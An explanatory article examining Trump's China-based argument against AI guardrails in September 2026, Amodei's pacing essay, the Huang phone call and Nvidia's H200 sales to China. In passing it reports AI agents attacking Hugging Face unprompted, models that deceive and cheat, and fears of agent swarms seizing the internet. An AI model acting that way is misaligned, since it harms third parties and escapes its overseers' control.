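# Competition with China as Trump's reason for rejecting AI guardrails in September 2026

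## What set off the argument over AI guardrails in September 2026?

In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected calls for new guardrails on artificial intelligence (AI), arguing mainly that they would help China overtake the United States. Unusually, the calls came from the heads of the companies that build the most advanced AI, who said publicly, within a few hours of one another, that their own industry should slow down.

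*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Google has its DeepMind laboratory, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has an AI arm, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These companies train and run their models in *data centers*, large buildings full of computers, and Nvidia sells many of the chips inside. Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not share the others' alarm. He has described the risks of AI as overblown, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

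*Guardrails* is a loose word for any rule, test or limit meant to keep AI systems safe, whether a legislature writes it, several companies agree on it or one company adopts it. *Pacing* is a narrower term for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A person can favor guardrails but oppose pacing, since a government could require safety tests without limiting the speed of development. Amodei wanted both, and people often treated the two as the same in the arguments that followed.

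### A resignation at Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. He added that the people building AI sincerely feared it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives toned this down for the press.

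According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at the two companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers inside the labs can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He found that reasoning too weak to keep working under, and he also thought private companies should not make this decision by themselves. A few days later, Trump would offer reasoning close to the researchers', with China as the competitor.

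The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.) Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

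Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's is a subjective guess, a seemingly arbitrary percentage over a possibly arbitrary span of years. That seems right about the percentage. The objection has less force against the other half of the reply, because the head of Anthropic's alignment science is well placed to know whether the company has a plan. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon, his former employee, much more than he disagreed.

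Worry had been growing inside the AI companies for months. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. It was a cautious request that did not yet call for a slowdown. The signatories made it because, they said, every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Also in July, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face although no one had told them to.

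### Saturday, 12 September

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He feared that this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

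His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He conceded that it had hurt no one and had done minimal economic damage. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents, just as badly aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no probability for this, and the attack is evidence about how AI agents can behave more than about how soon they could do damage on that scale.

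Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing AI development. Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023, but he says nobody could have used the extra time well then, because models were too weak to show the failures that safety researchers needed to study. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these failures. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and finally among governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models.

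His rivals rarely agree with him, but this time they did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) traces their responses through the day. About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and added "Dario is right". Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said that the essay's direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

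These endorsements differ in how much they commit anyone to. Musk's was three words long, and Hassabis endorsed a general direction. Altman went furthest. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Altman also answered the competition argument, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he wanted the government's help with international coordination. None of the companies had announced a moratorium on training new models. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) that until they did, they were not actually slowing down.

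Some people doubted the executives' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official with a following in Silicon Valley, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries with no such scruples catch up. Late on Saturday he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture" (companies shaping the rules to suit themselves) or "an election-season psyop". Berkowitz was milder, suggesting that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Mok thought the messages almost seemed coordinated but did not dismiss the executives' sincerity.

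There is at least one piece of evidence on the other side. In an interview released the same Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. If that is the real reason, he accepted a large and immediate cost, though companies also postpone share sales for other reasons.

### Seven weeks before an election

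The midterm elections on 3 November would decide control of Congress. AI had become an issue in them well before Coxon resigned, mostly because of data centers rather than superintelligence. Companies were putting data centers in small towns across the country, and nearby voters of both parties objected to the loss of farmland, the strain on water supplies and rising electricity bills. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), many candidates, including Republicans, were keeping their distance from the projects, while Trump continued to support them. Voters also worried about jobs and AI's effect on their children's education.

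Warnings from inside the industry made these local grievances a national issue, and Democrats took it up. In the week of Coxon's resignation, former President Barack Obama had advised his party to campaign on AI with a plan for safety, child protection and workers who might lose their jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, went much further, agreeing with Coxon and promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

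On the day the essay appeared, Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and White House chief of staff, called it an admission that the country was "driving down a dark, winding road on wet pavement with the headlights off". He then asked where Trump was and suggested that he had nodded off again, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Emanuel used a technical essay about the speed of model development to accuse Trump of negligence, which made any concession to Amodei look like a concession to the Democrats in an election season.

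Republicans in Congress were under pressure as well. Lawmakers were urging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session and act on AI, and the leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, criticized Republican leaders for letting members go home for the end of September. On Sunday 13 September, before Trump had set out his own case in full, Johnson accepted that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures". He wanted to hold one big meeting of the industry's leaders and said he had discussed the issue with Trump. But he also saw no need for panic and warned against losing the American edge over China, which he called a matter of national security.

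Trump had probably heard from at least one of the executives in person. The television channel MS Now, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Altman had asked for a private meeting and that the two men had talked backstage at the Republican convention on Thursday 10 September about AI and its growing power. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*Trump privately met with OpenAI's Altman at GOP convention, MS Now reports*, 2026). ABC News later reported that the two had met that week on the sidelines of the convention in Dallas, citing a person who asked for anonymity and stressed that Altman regularly talks with lawmakers in both parties. The meeting therefore seems fairly well established. What Altman asked for there, if anything, is not public.

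### Monday, 14 September

On the Monday, Microsoft also published a 37-page draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code is meant to guide those models from 2027. Under the draft, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand. It must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, so that it does not break rules to finish a task. The company invited public comment for six weeks.

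Microsoft's draft was mostly separate from the weekend's events, despite its timing. The company had been working on it for five or six months, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The draft is a voluntary guardrail, one company's rules for its own products, and those provisions don't address the speed of development. Still, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, used the occasion to call the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot" and say it was time for the labs to coordinate.

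The other event was a fall in technology shares. Nvidia closed 3.4% lower, and in Tokyo SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7%. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, attributed the fall to the industry leaders' warnings. The wider market fell less. The Nasdaq, which is heavy with technology companies, closed down 0.6% after falling 1.3% early on, and the broader S&P 500 lost 0.5%.

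Investors had other bad news that Monday. Oil came close to $110 a barrel in the morning because of fighting in the Middle East, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly touched 5%. But high oil prices and interest rates hurt most companies, and more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day. Software firms such as Adobe and Autodesk were among those that rose, after falling earlier in the year on fears that AI-powered competitors would take their business. That pattern fits investors reacting to the prospect of slower AI development, though the size of the effect is unclear.

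On Monday morning, chipmakers such as Intel and AMD were down between 5% and 6%, while shares in Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta rose. Luria argued that a slowdown hurts the firms that sell equipment for data centers far more than the firms that buy it, because the buyers can stop building, keep the cash and go on earning from what they already have. Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other developers would use the time to catch up. He also argued that China was not slowing down, since one of its leading AI companies, Z.AI, had raised another $5 billion over the weekend.

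Trump had spent that weekend at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. On Sunday a reporter there asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation, and he gave a brief answer about staying ahead of China. On Monday he replied at length on social media.

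## What exactly did Trump argue?

Trump made his case in a string of posts on Truth Social, his social media platform, and repeated much of it that day in a phone call with Huang. He argued that only China would gain if the United States held AI back, that the fear of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and that the government already had all the power it needed over AI companies. Some of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

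Trump had been milder in Ireland the day before. He accepted that AI needed some regulation, according to a report on PBS News, but named no rule he would support and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins.

### The posts in order

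Trump's first post went up shortly before 10 a.m. in Washington. Chitwood (2026) quoted most of it in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. He said his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things. His example was Amodei, who he said was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

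Jackson and Rozen (2026), in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, gave more weight to the next line, in which Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He then called what his opponents were doing to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He followed this with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, took to mean that China would be the main winner of a slowdown.

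By early afternoon AP was quoting a second post, in which Trump said people were concerned about AI because "the United States is leading, by a lot, every other country", and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" He had already said in January that the country was leading China by a lot, a claim that Tuquero (2026) examined in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*. He had also used the golden goose metaphor by 31 August, but only for data centers. He warned then that communities that turned them away would end up "backwards and poor" and have only themselves to blame, as Herrington (2026) reported in *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards and Poor'*.

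Trump opened a long afternoon post by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He went on to say that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to a later version of the AP story carried by ABC News.

Trump made two factual claims in the same post, and Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, found no source for either. Trump wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" a policy of letting AI develop unhindered, but did not say where Xi had announced it. He also wrote that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had said the week before that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish data center sites, but the explanation about permits was Trump's, and he cited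 no statement from the company. He called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History".

Later in the afternoon, Trump wrote that those who say AI will destroy the world and data centers are bad for a neighborhood "are the same people" who had recently expected climate change to end the world. Eastman (2026) quotes the post approvingly in *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*.

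Trump posted three more times in less than 20 minutes, according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", said people would soon find out whom they were working for, and called himself "the Hoax Buster". In the last post, he blamed it all on "Radical Left Dumocrats". That day he also called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). RTL Today counted six posts in all, while Reese (2026), a hostile commentator on Substack, counted seven over almost ten hours.

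"Radical Left" poorly describes the people Trump was answering. Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay, and Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had asked for "some guardrails" on the Sunday. Roytburg also describes an alliance against AI between Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

### Six premises

Trump never set the argument out step by step. Put in order, it looks like this:

1. The United States leads the world in AI ("by a lot").
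2. Whoever wins the race in AI gains a decisive advantage ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!").
3. New restrictions would slow American companies down, or even ruin them ("oblivion and bankruptcy").
4. China would not slow down (the announcement he attributed to Xi).
5. The economic gains from AI depend on building it fast (the "Golden Goose").
6. The danger is imaginary (a "HOAX"), or existing powers and a strong president already cover it.

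The conclusion is that the United States should not adopt new guardrails.

The argument about China depends on premises 2, 3 and 4, and fails if any of them is false. If winning brings no decisive advantage, falling a few months behind is an ordinary commercial setback. If a particular rule doesn't slow American developers, China gains nothing from it. If China slowed down as well, the two countries' relative positions would stay the same.

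Trump stressed premise 1, that the US leads China "by a lot", but a large lead makes his conclusion harder to support. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best American models were twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones and that safety tests delayed American companies by one month. The US would still be eleven months ahead. His argument is stronger when the lead is small. If the lead were three months and the rules caused a six-month delay, the US would fall three months behind.

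Trump could reply that a lead is worth protecting whatever its size, because nobody knows which stage of the race will decide it. Amodei's essay supports this reply. If AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, as Amodei says, losing a month now might matter more than losing one later. But Trump mainly used the lead to explain why people object to AI at all.

Even if premises 2, 3 and 4 are true, the conclusion follows only if losing to China is worse, after accounting for likelihood, than whatever the guardrails might have prevented. Hubinger and Amodei fear that people could lose control of AI altogether, in which case it would matter little which country had built it. Trump therefore has to assume premise 6, that such a loss of control is too unlikely to count or that he can prevent it without new rules.

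Premise 5 supports a separate argument that would apply even without competition from China. If restrictions slow the industry, and the country's prosperity depends on the industry's speed, then restrictions make Americans poorer. That loss is real, and people who want guardrails ought to count it, but a modest loss of growth could be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe. The economic argument therefore also depends on premise 6.

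### If the danger is a hoax, China is beside the point

Premise 6 contains two claims with different consequences. If the danger is a hoax, guardrails have drawbacks and no benefits, and a president should refuse them whatever China does. If Xi offered to match every American restriction in a way the United States could verify, someone who opposed guardrails because of China would have to reconsider, but someone who thought the danger was a hoax would turn the offer down.

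Trump gave both reasons on the same day, so the posts alone don't show how he would respond to such an offer. His government was acting as though the risks might be real. Jackson and Rozen mention an earlier Reuters report that American and Chinese officials were planning to meet in mid-September to discuss the risks of AI.

Trump's other claim is that existing powers are enough. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported it as a claim that the industry is already regulated. This is a more serious position, close to *light-touch regulation*, a policy of few binding rules in advance that relies on existing law, voluntary commitments and case-by-case intervention. There is a fair case for it, because legislatures are slow, AI changes within months, and a government that can step in when something goes wrong may do better than one applying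 a rule that suited last year's models.

However, this claim implies two things that Trump denied elsewhere. The first is that there is something to guard against, since he boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. He did not say which things. AP's report mentions the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a security risk and a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models. The second is that the government can restrain a leading American developer without losing the race to China. If the ban did not lose the race, then premise 3 is not true of restrictions in general, and the question becomes which restrictions would set the United States back too far.

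The two halves of premise 6 can be reconciled by separating what people do with AI from what AI does unprompted. On this reading, the law can deal with companies that misbehave, while a takeover by machines is a fantasy. But the attack on Hugging Face falls between human misconduct and machine takeover, because nobody had told the agents to carry it out. Criminal law works mostly by deterring people, and it is unclear whom it would have deterred in that case.

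AP compared Trump's claim that a strong president is a guardrail with his 2016 line, "I alone can fix it". Even if people trust his judgment completely, that safeguard lasts only until he leaves office, and companies cannot plan around it as they could around a published rule.

The hoax claim is also hard to reconcile with premise 2. For the winner in AI to win everything, AI has to be enormously powerful, and it is hard to dismiss the dangers of a technology that powerful. In earlier remarks, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Trump*, Trump himself called AI bigger than the internet and perhaps the biggest thing in hundreds of years, and then said that it was "mostly good". The hoax claim and premise 2 don't strictly contradict each other, since a technology can decide a contest between countries and still stay under human control. Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison, but few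 people would cite them as a reason to do without guardrails.

The argument also does not count against everything the executives had asked for. Premise 4 is a reason not to slow down alone, but Altman and Amodei both wanted governments to coordinate, and the premise would not apply under an agreement that bound China. It is a stronger objection to coordination only among companies in democracies, which would leave Chinese developers free to carry on. To use the argument against outside evaluators, Trump would need to show that having them inside the companies slows the work down much.

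### Data centers and safety rules

Throughout the day Trump wrote about opposition to data centers and calls for safety rules on AI models as a single movement. He said the "SICK conspiracy" was against both data centers and AI, and that "the same people" were behind both campaigns. Reporters interpreted him differently. AP understood his line about the United States leading "by a lot" as his explanation for concerns about AI, while CNBC, in the passage that Eastman quotes, understood it as his explanation for the backlash against data centers.

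The disputes over data centers and AI safety are different and largely involve different people. Families who object to a nearby data center worry about farmland, water and electricity bills, while Amodei and Altman, whose companies depend on data centers, worry about what the models might do. Requiring companies to test their models before release would not save any farmland, nor would refusing a building permit make any model safer.

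Mixing the two disputes matters because Trump ends up using evidence about one to argue the other. In August his golden goose was the data center, and he warned that a town without one would stay poor. By mid-September he was using the same image against people who wanted AI developed more slowly. His one concrete example of American rules driving investment abroad was Google's plan for Finland, which concerns building permits. Even if he was right about Google's reasons, the example isn't evidence of what safety tests on models would cost.

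There are some reasons to treat them together. Slower development of models would probably reduce demand for chips and buildings, and investors seem to have thought so that Monday. Some politicians also campaign on both at once. A zoning board and a safety regulator can both hinder a policy of building as much as possible as quickly as possible. But the reasons for removing one obstacle may not justify removing the other.

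The conspiracy claim also conflates who would benefit from a slowdown with who is behind the criticism. China may well be happy about a slowdown, but Trump also claimed that the critics are working for people without America's interests at heart. He had hinted at this before. In the remarks that Grabien transcribed, he said that many people thought the local resistance to data centers was "China-oriented", and that China was spending a lot of money to promote it. On 14 September he promised only that people would "soon" find out. Even proof that China paid for protests against data centers would not settle whether Amodei was right about the models.

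### Vance's milder version

Vice President JD Vance made a more moderate case that Monday morning. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) has the fullest account. Vance said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly, but that the country was in an arms race with China. He also said, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything."

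Vance's position allows that the risks are real and that some regulation is right, so it does not depend on the hoax claim. He used China as a reason to be careful about which rules to adopt. That is much easier to defend than "no new guardrails", and it is close to what Johnson had said on the Sunday, but it is also much less definite. Almost everyone in the dispute, including Amodei, would say they wanted to regulate smartly, and Vance's reported remarks did not identify a rule that would count as smart.

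Trump found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Sacks had made much the same accusation on the Saturday, when he spoke of regulatory capture. Garekar writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, which are separate charges (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

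Trump's question about "oblivion and bankruptcy" implies that the rules would ruin the companies asking for them. If so, self-interest is unlikely to explain the request, and people usually find someone more credible when they argue against their own interests. Vance's Trojan horse comparison implies the opposite, that the rules would quietly help the big companies, perhaps by burdening smaller rivals who could not afford to comply. These arguments conflict, because the same rule cannot both bankrupt Anthropic and entrench it. Vance's suspicion is reasonable, and a lawmaker could test it by looking at who would pay for a particular rule.

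## What happened in the call with Nvidia's chief executive, and what does Nvidia stand to gain?

Trump phoned Jensen Huang on the morning of 14 September, halfway through Huang's onstage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker so that the crowd could hear. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump began by joking that Huang could design the most complex computer chip in the world but couldn't work out the speakerphone. The hosts of the All-In podcast run the summit, and one of them, David Sacks, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic two days earlier to slow down without waiting for the government. The crowd was friendly and applauded.

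Trump told Huang, "The robots will not be taking over." He said that AI would not take over the rest of the world either, and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) has the fullest version of these lines. Trump then said the pushback against AI was playing into the hands of people who "don't want to see it happen". He said those people might be political, or "it could also be China".

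Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." He also promised Trump that "everybody wins in the AI race of America", including every industry, company and state. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Huang also credited the president with seeing through the complexities of the issue.

Trump made a weaker claim about China on the phone than in his posts, where he wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. During the call, he mentioned China as a possible beneficiary, after his political opponents at home. In the remarks reporters quoted, he did not explain how slower American development would help China or say how far ahead the United States was.

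He spent part of the call on data centers and criticized states that refuse to permit them. He said data centers make people and states wealthy, and "it's the oil of the next 20, 25 years". By "it" he may have meant the data centers or AI as a whole, two subjects that his posts also blur.

### Where Huang disagreed

Huang did not contradict Trump on the phone, but his other remarks in the same appearance differed from the president's position. He praised Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the week before, for having "great courage", and said organizations should take whistleblowers seriously. On the same day, Trump called opponents of AI traitors and leakers.

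The difference matters because a hoax requires someone who is trying to deceive. If Coxon was brave to speak up, he presumably believed what he said, so he was at worst mistaken. Huang did think Coxon was mistaken about the largest claim, since he rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science". That is a reasonable complaint about a guess like Evan Hubinger's. But no measurement shows that the probability of that is close to zero either, so the complaint is a better reason for uncertainty than for confidence that nothing will go wrong.

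Huang also said that an AI developer whose people feel it is "out of control" ought to pause or pace its work. Taken literally, this means he accepts that pacing is sometimes right. His condition may already have been met, since the July attack on Hugging Face fits one natural meaning of "out of control". In the reported remarks, Huang did not say whether he thought the attack qualified.

Huang's test leaves the decision to each company, which is what Coxon had objected to. A company that felt out of control would still fear that a competitor would overtake it if it stopped. Huang's advice therefore works best for a company without close rivals, but frontier AI companies have several.

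Huang argued that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He is partly right, because a company can do more safety work without doing less of everything else, and customers may prefer products that behave predictably. But his point weakens Trump's argument, which depends on guardrails slowing American companies down. If speed and safety are compatible, at least some safety rules would barely slow those companies, and China would gain little from them. Amodei would probably reply that the two were compatible for years but no longer are, because the models now improve faster than researchers can study them.

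The week before the summit, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," according to Scribner. Scribner took him to be suggesting that alarm about AI and cybersecurity can bring the security industry business. Huang then asked who wouldn't want their market to be "hysterical about their product".

This is plausible as a remark about firms that sell protection against hackers. It may partly apply to the AI developers too, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But it fits the events of that weekend less well, because Amodei and Altman were asking for their own products to improve more slowly, and investors responded by selling shares in the companies that supply them.

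### What Nvidia gains from speed

Nvidia had gained more than any other firm from the boom in data centers, which made it the most valuable company in the world. In mid-November it was worth about $4 trillion. At that valuation, the 3.4% fall in its shares on the day of the call would be a loss of roughly $136 billion. Huang owned about 3.61% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), so his share of that loss would be almost $5 billion.

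Under Huang, Nvidia has also invested much of its cash in cloud providers, suppliers and the biggest AI labs, so it stands to gain if these companies grow, in addition to what it earns when the labs buy chips. It loses sales when an AI developer slows down and spends less on equipment.

Huang may still be right, as people with an interest in a claim often are. But he had just explained other people's alarm by asking who profits from it, and Nvidia clearly stands to profit from his own position. Few people know more than Huang about the hardware behind AI, though that expertise is some distance from the point in dispute, which is whether anyone can control what very capable models do.

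The call also helped Trump, who could show that the head of the world's most valuable company was on his side on a day when the best-known AI executives were backing Amodei. The two men were already close. Huang had traveled with Trump to Beijing in May, and *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Huang as one of the president's closest allies in Silicon Valley.

### The chips Nvidia sells to China

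Huang also wanted Washington's permission to sell to China. The United States introduced *export controls* (government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad) on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits.

Trump's second administration has changed course several times on exporting AI chips to China. It halted exports in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipping the H20, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump approved sales of the H200, a powerful processor for training and running advanced models. In January 2026, his administration began reviewing H200 export applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

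The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where the government charges the tariff before they go on to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

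After that, the obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It approved imports case by case, and the first H200s reached China only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each buyer's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten companies had the full allowance, Washington had cleared the sale of up to a million chips.

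*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The call at the All-In Summit came in the middle of that quarter. Trump told the audience that the pushback against AI might be helping China, while Nvidia, with his permission, was selling China some of the hardware it needed to compete.

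The trade stopped soon afterwards. Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, but he had been under pressure over reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman whom the American authorities suspect of spying for Beijing. China denies that she is a spy. Her former employer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of helping China get restricted Nvidia chips. It has denied wrongdoing.

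Five days later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security policy and export controls the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

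By the end of 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, but no report of the halt mentions Washington withdrawing its permission. In November, around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

### Renting what they cannot buy

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on a data center in another country and sending its work there over the internet. The older export controls were written for physical shipments and left this route largely open. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to close it.

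Overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is really using their machines. Nvidia and other American chipmakers need new licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to hinder companies from "countries of concern" that use American chips "to train advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

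Congress had been pressing for similar restrictions. The House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, on remote access, and senators had proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China and requiring the Commerce Department to track where chips end up, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). After the reports about Huang, lawmakers of both parties pushed harder for tighter limits, according to *Nvidia scandal puts US-China AI rivalry under spotlight ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

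### Can Trump oppose guardrails because of China and still sell it chips?

On its face, Trump's position on guardrails conflicts with his decision on the H200. Someone who opposes a safety test because it might delay American developers by a month should be equally worried by a chip sale that saves Chinese developers a month, since both would narrow the American lead by the same amount.

Huang argues that selling chips to China protects the American lead. He told officials in Washington that the more widely American technology is used, the easier it is for the United States to stay ahead. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to "concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country". His reasoning is roughly that developers who train their models on Nvidia's chips write their software to suit them, and switching to another make is slow and expensive. Each chip Nvidia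 sells in China also takes a sale from a Chinese manufacturer, leaving it with less money and experience to improve its own chips. On this view, a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a large captive market, and in a few years the United States might have no hold over them.

The administration has taken up part of this argument. Even while restricting remote access, it said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Another argument for sales to China is that they bring in money Nvidia can spend on research in the United States, as well as tariff revenue for the government. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price of the chips, it would have raised about $600 million from the quarter's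 $2.4 billion in sales.

A defender of the policy can add that Nvidia now makes better chips than the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China. On this view, the policy gives Chinese companies hardware good enough to keep them as customers without putting them ahead.

The argument about dependence is the strongest of these, but Beijing's conduct is mixed evidence for it. The Chinese government restricted imports of a chip that its own companies wanted, which suggests that it too thinks dependence on Nvidia would be a weakness. But the plan may fail because Beijing wants to avoid that dependence. If China has decided to build its own chips, it will buy foreign ones only until it can do without them, and the sales will help it through its most difficult years. The argument about revenue looks weaker. As recently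 as August, Nvidia was planning on no data center revenue from China, so its research can hardly have depended on that revenue.

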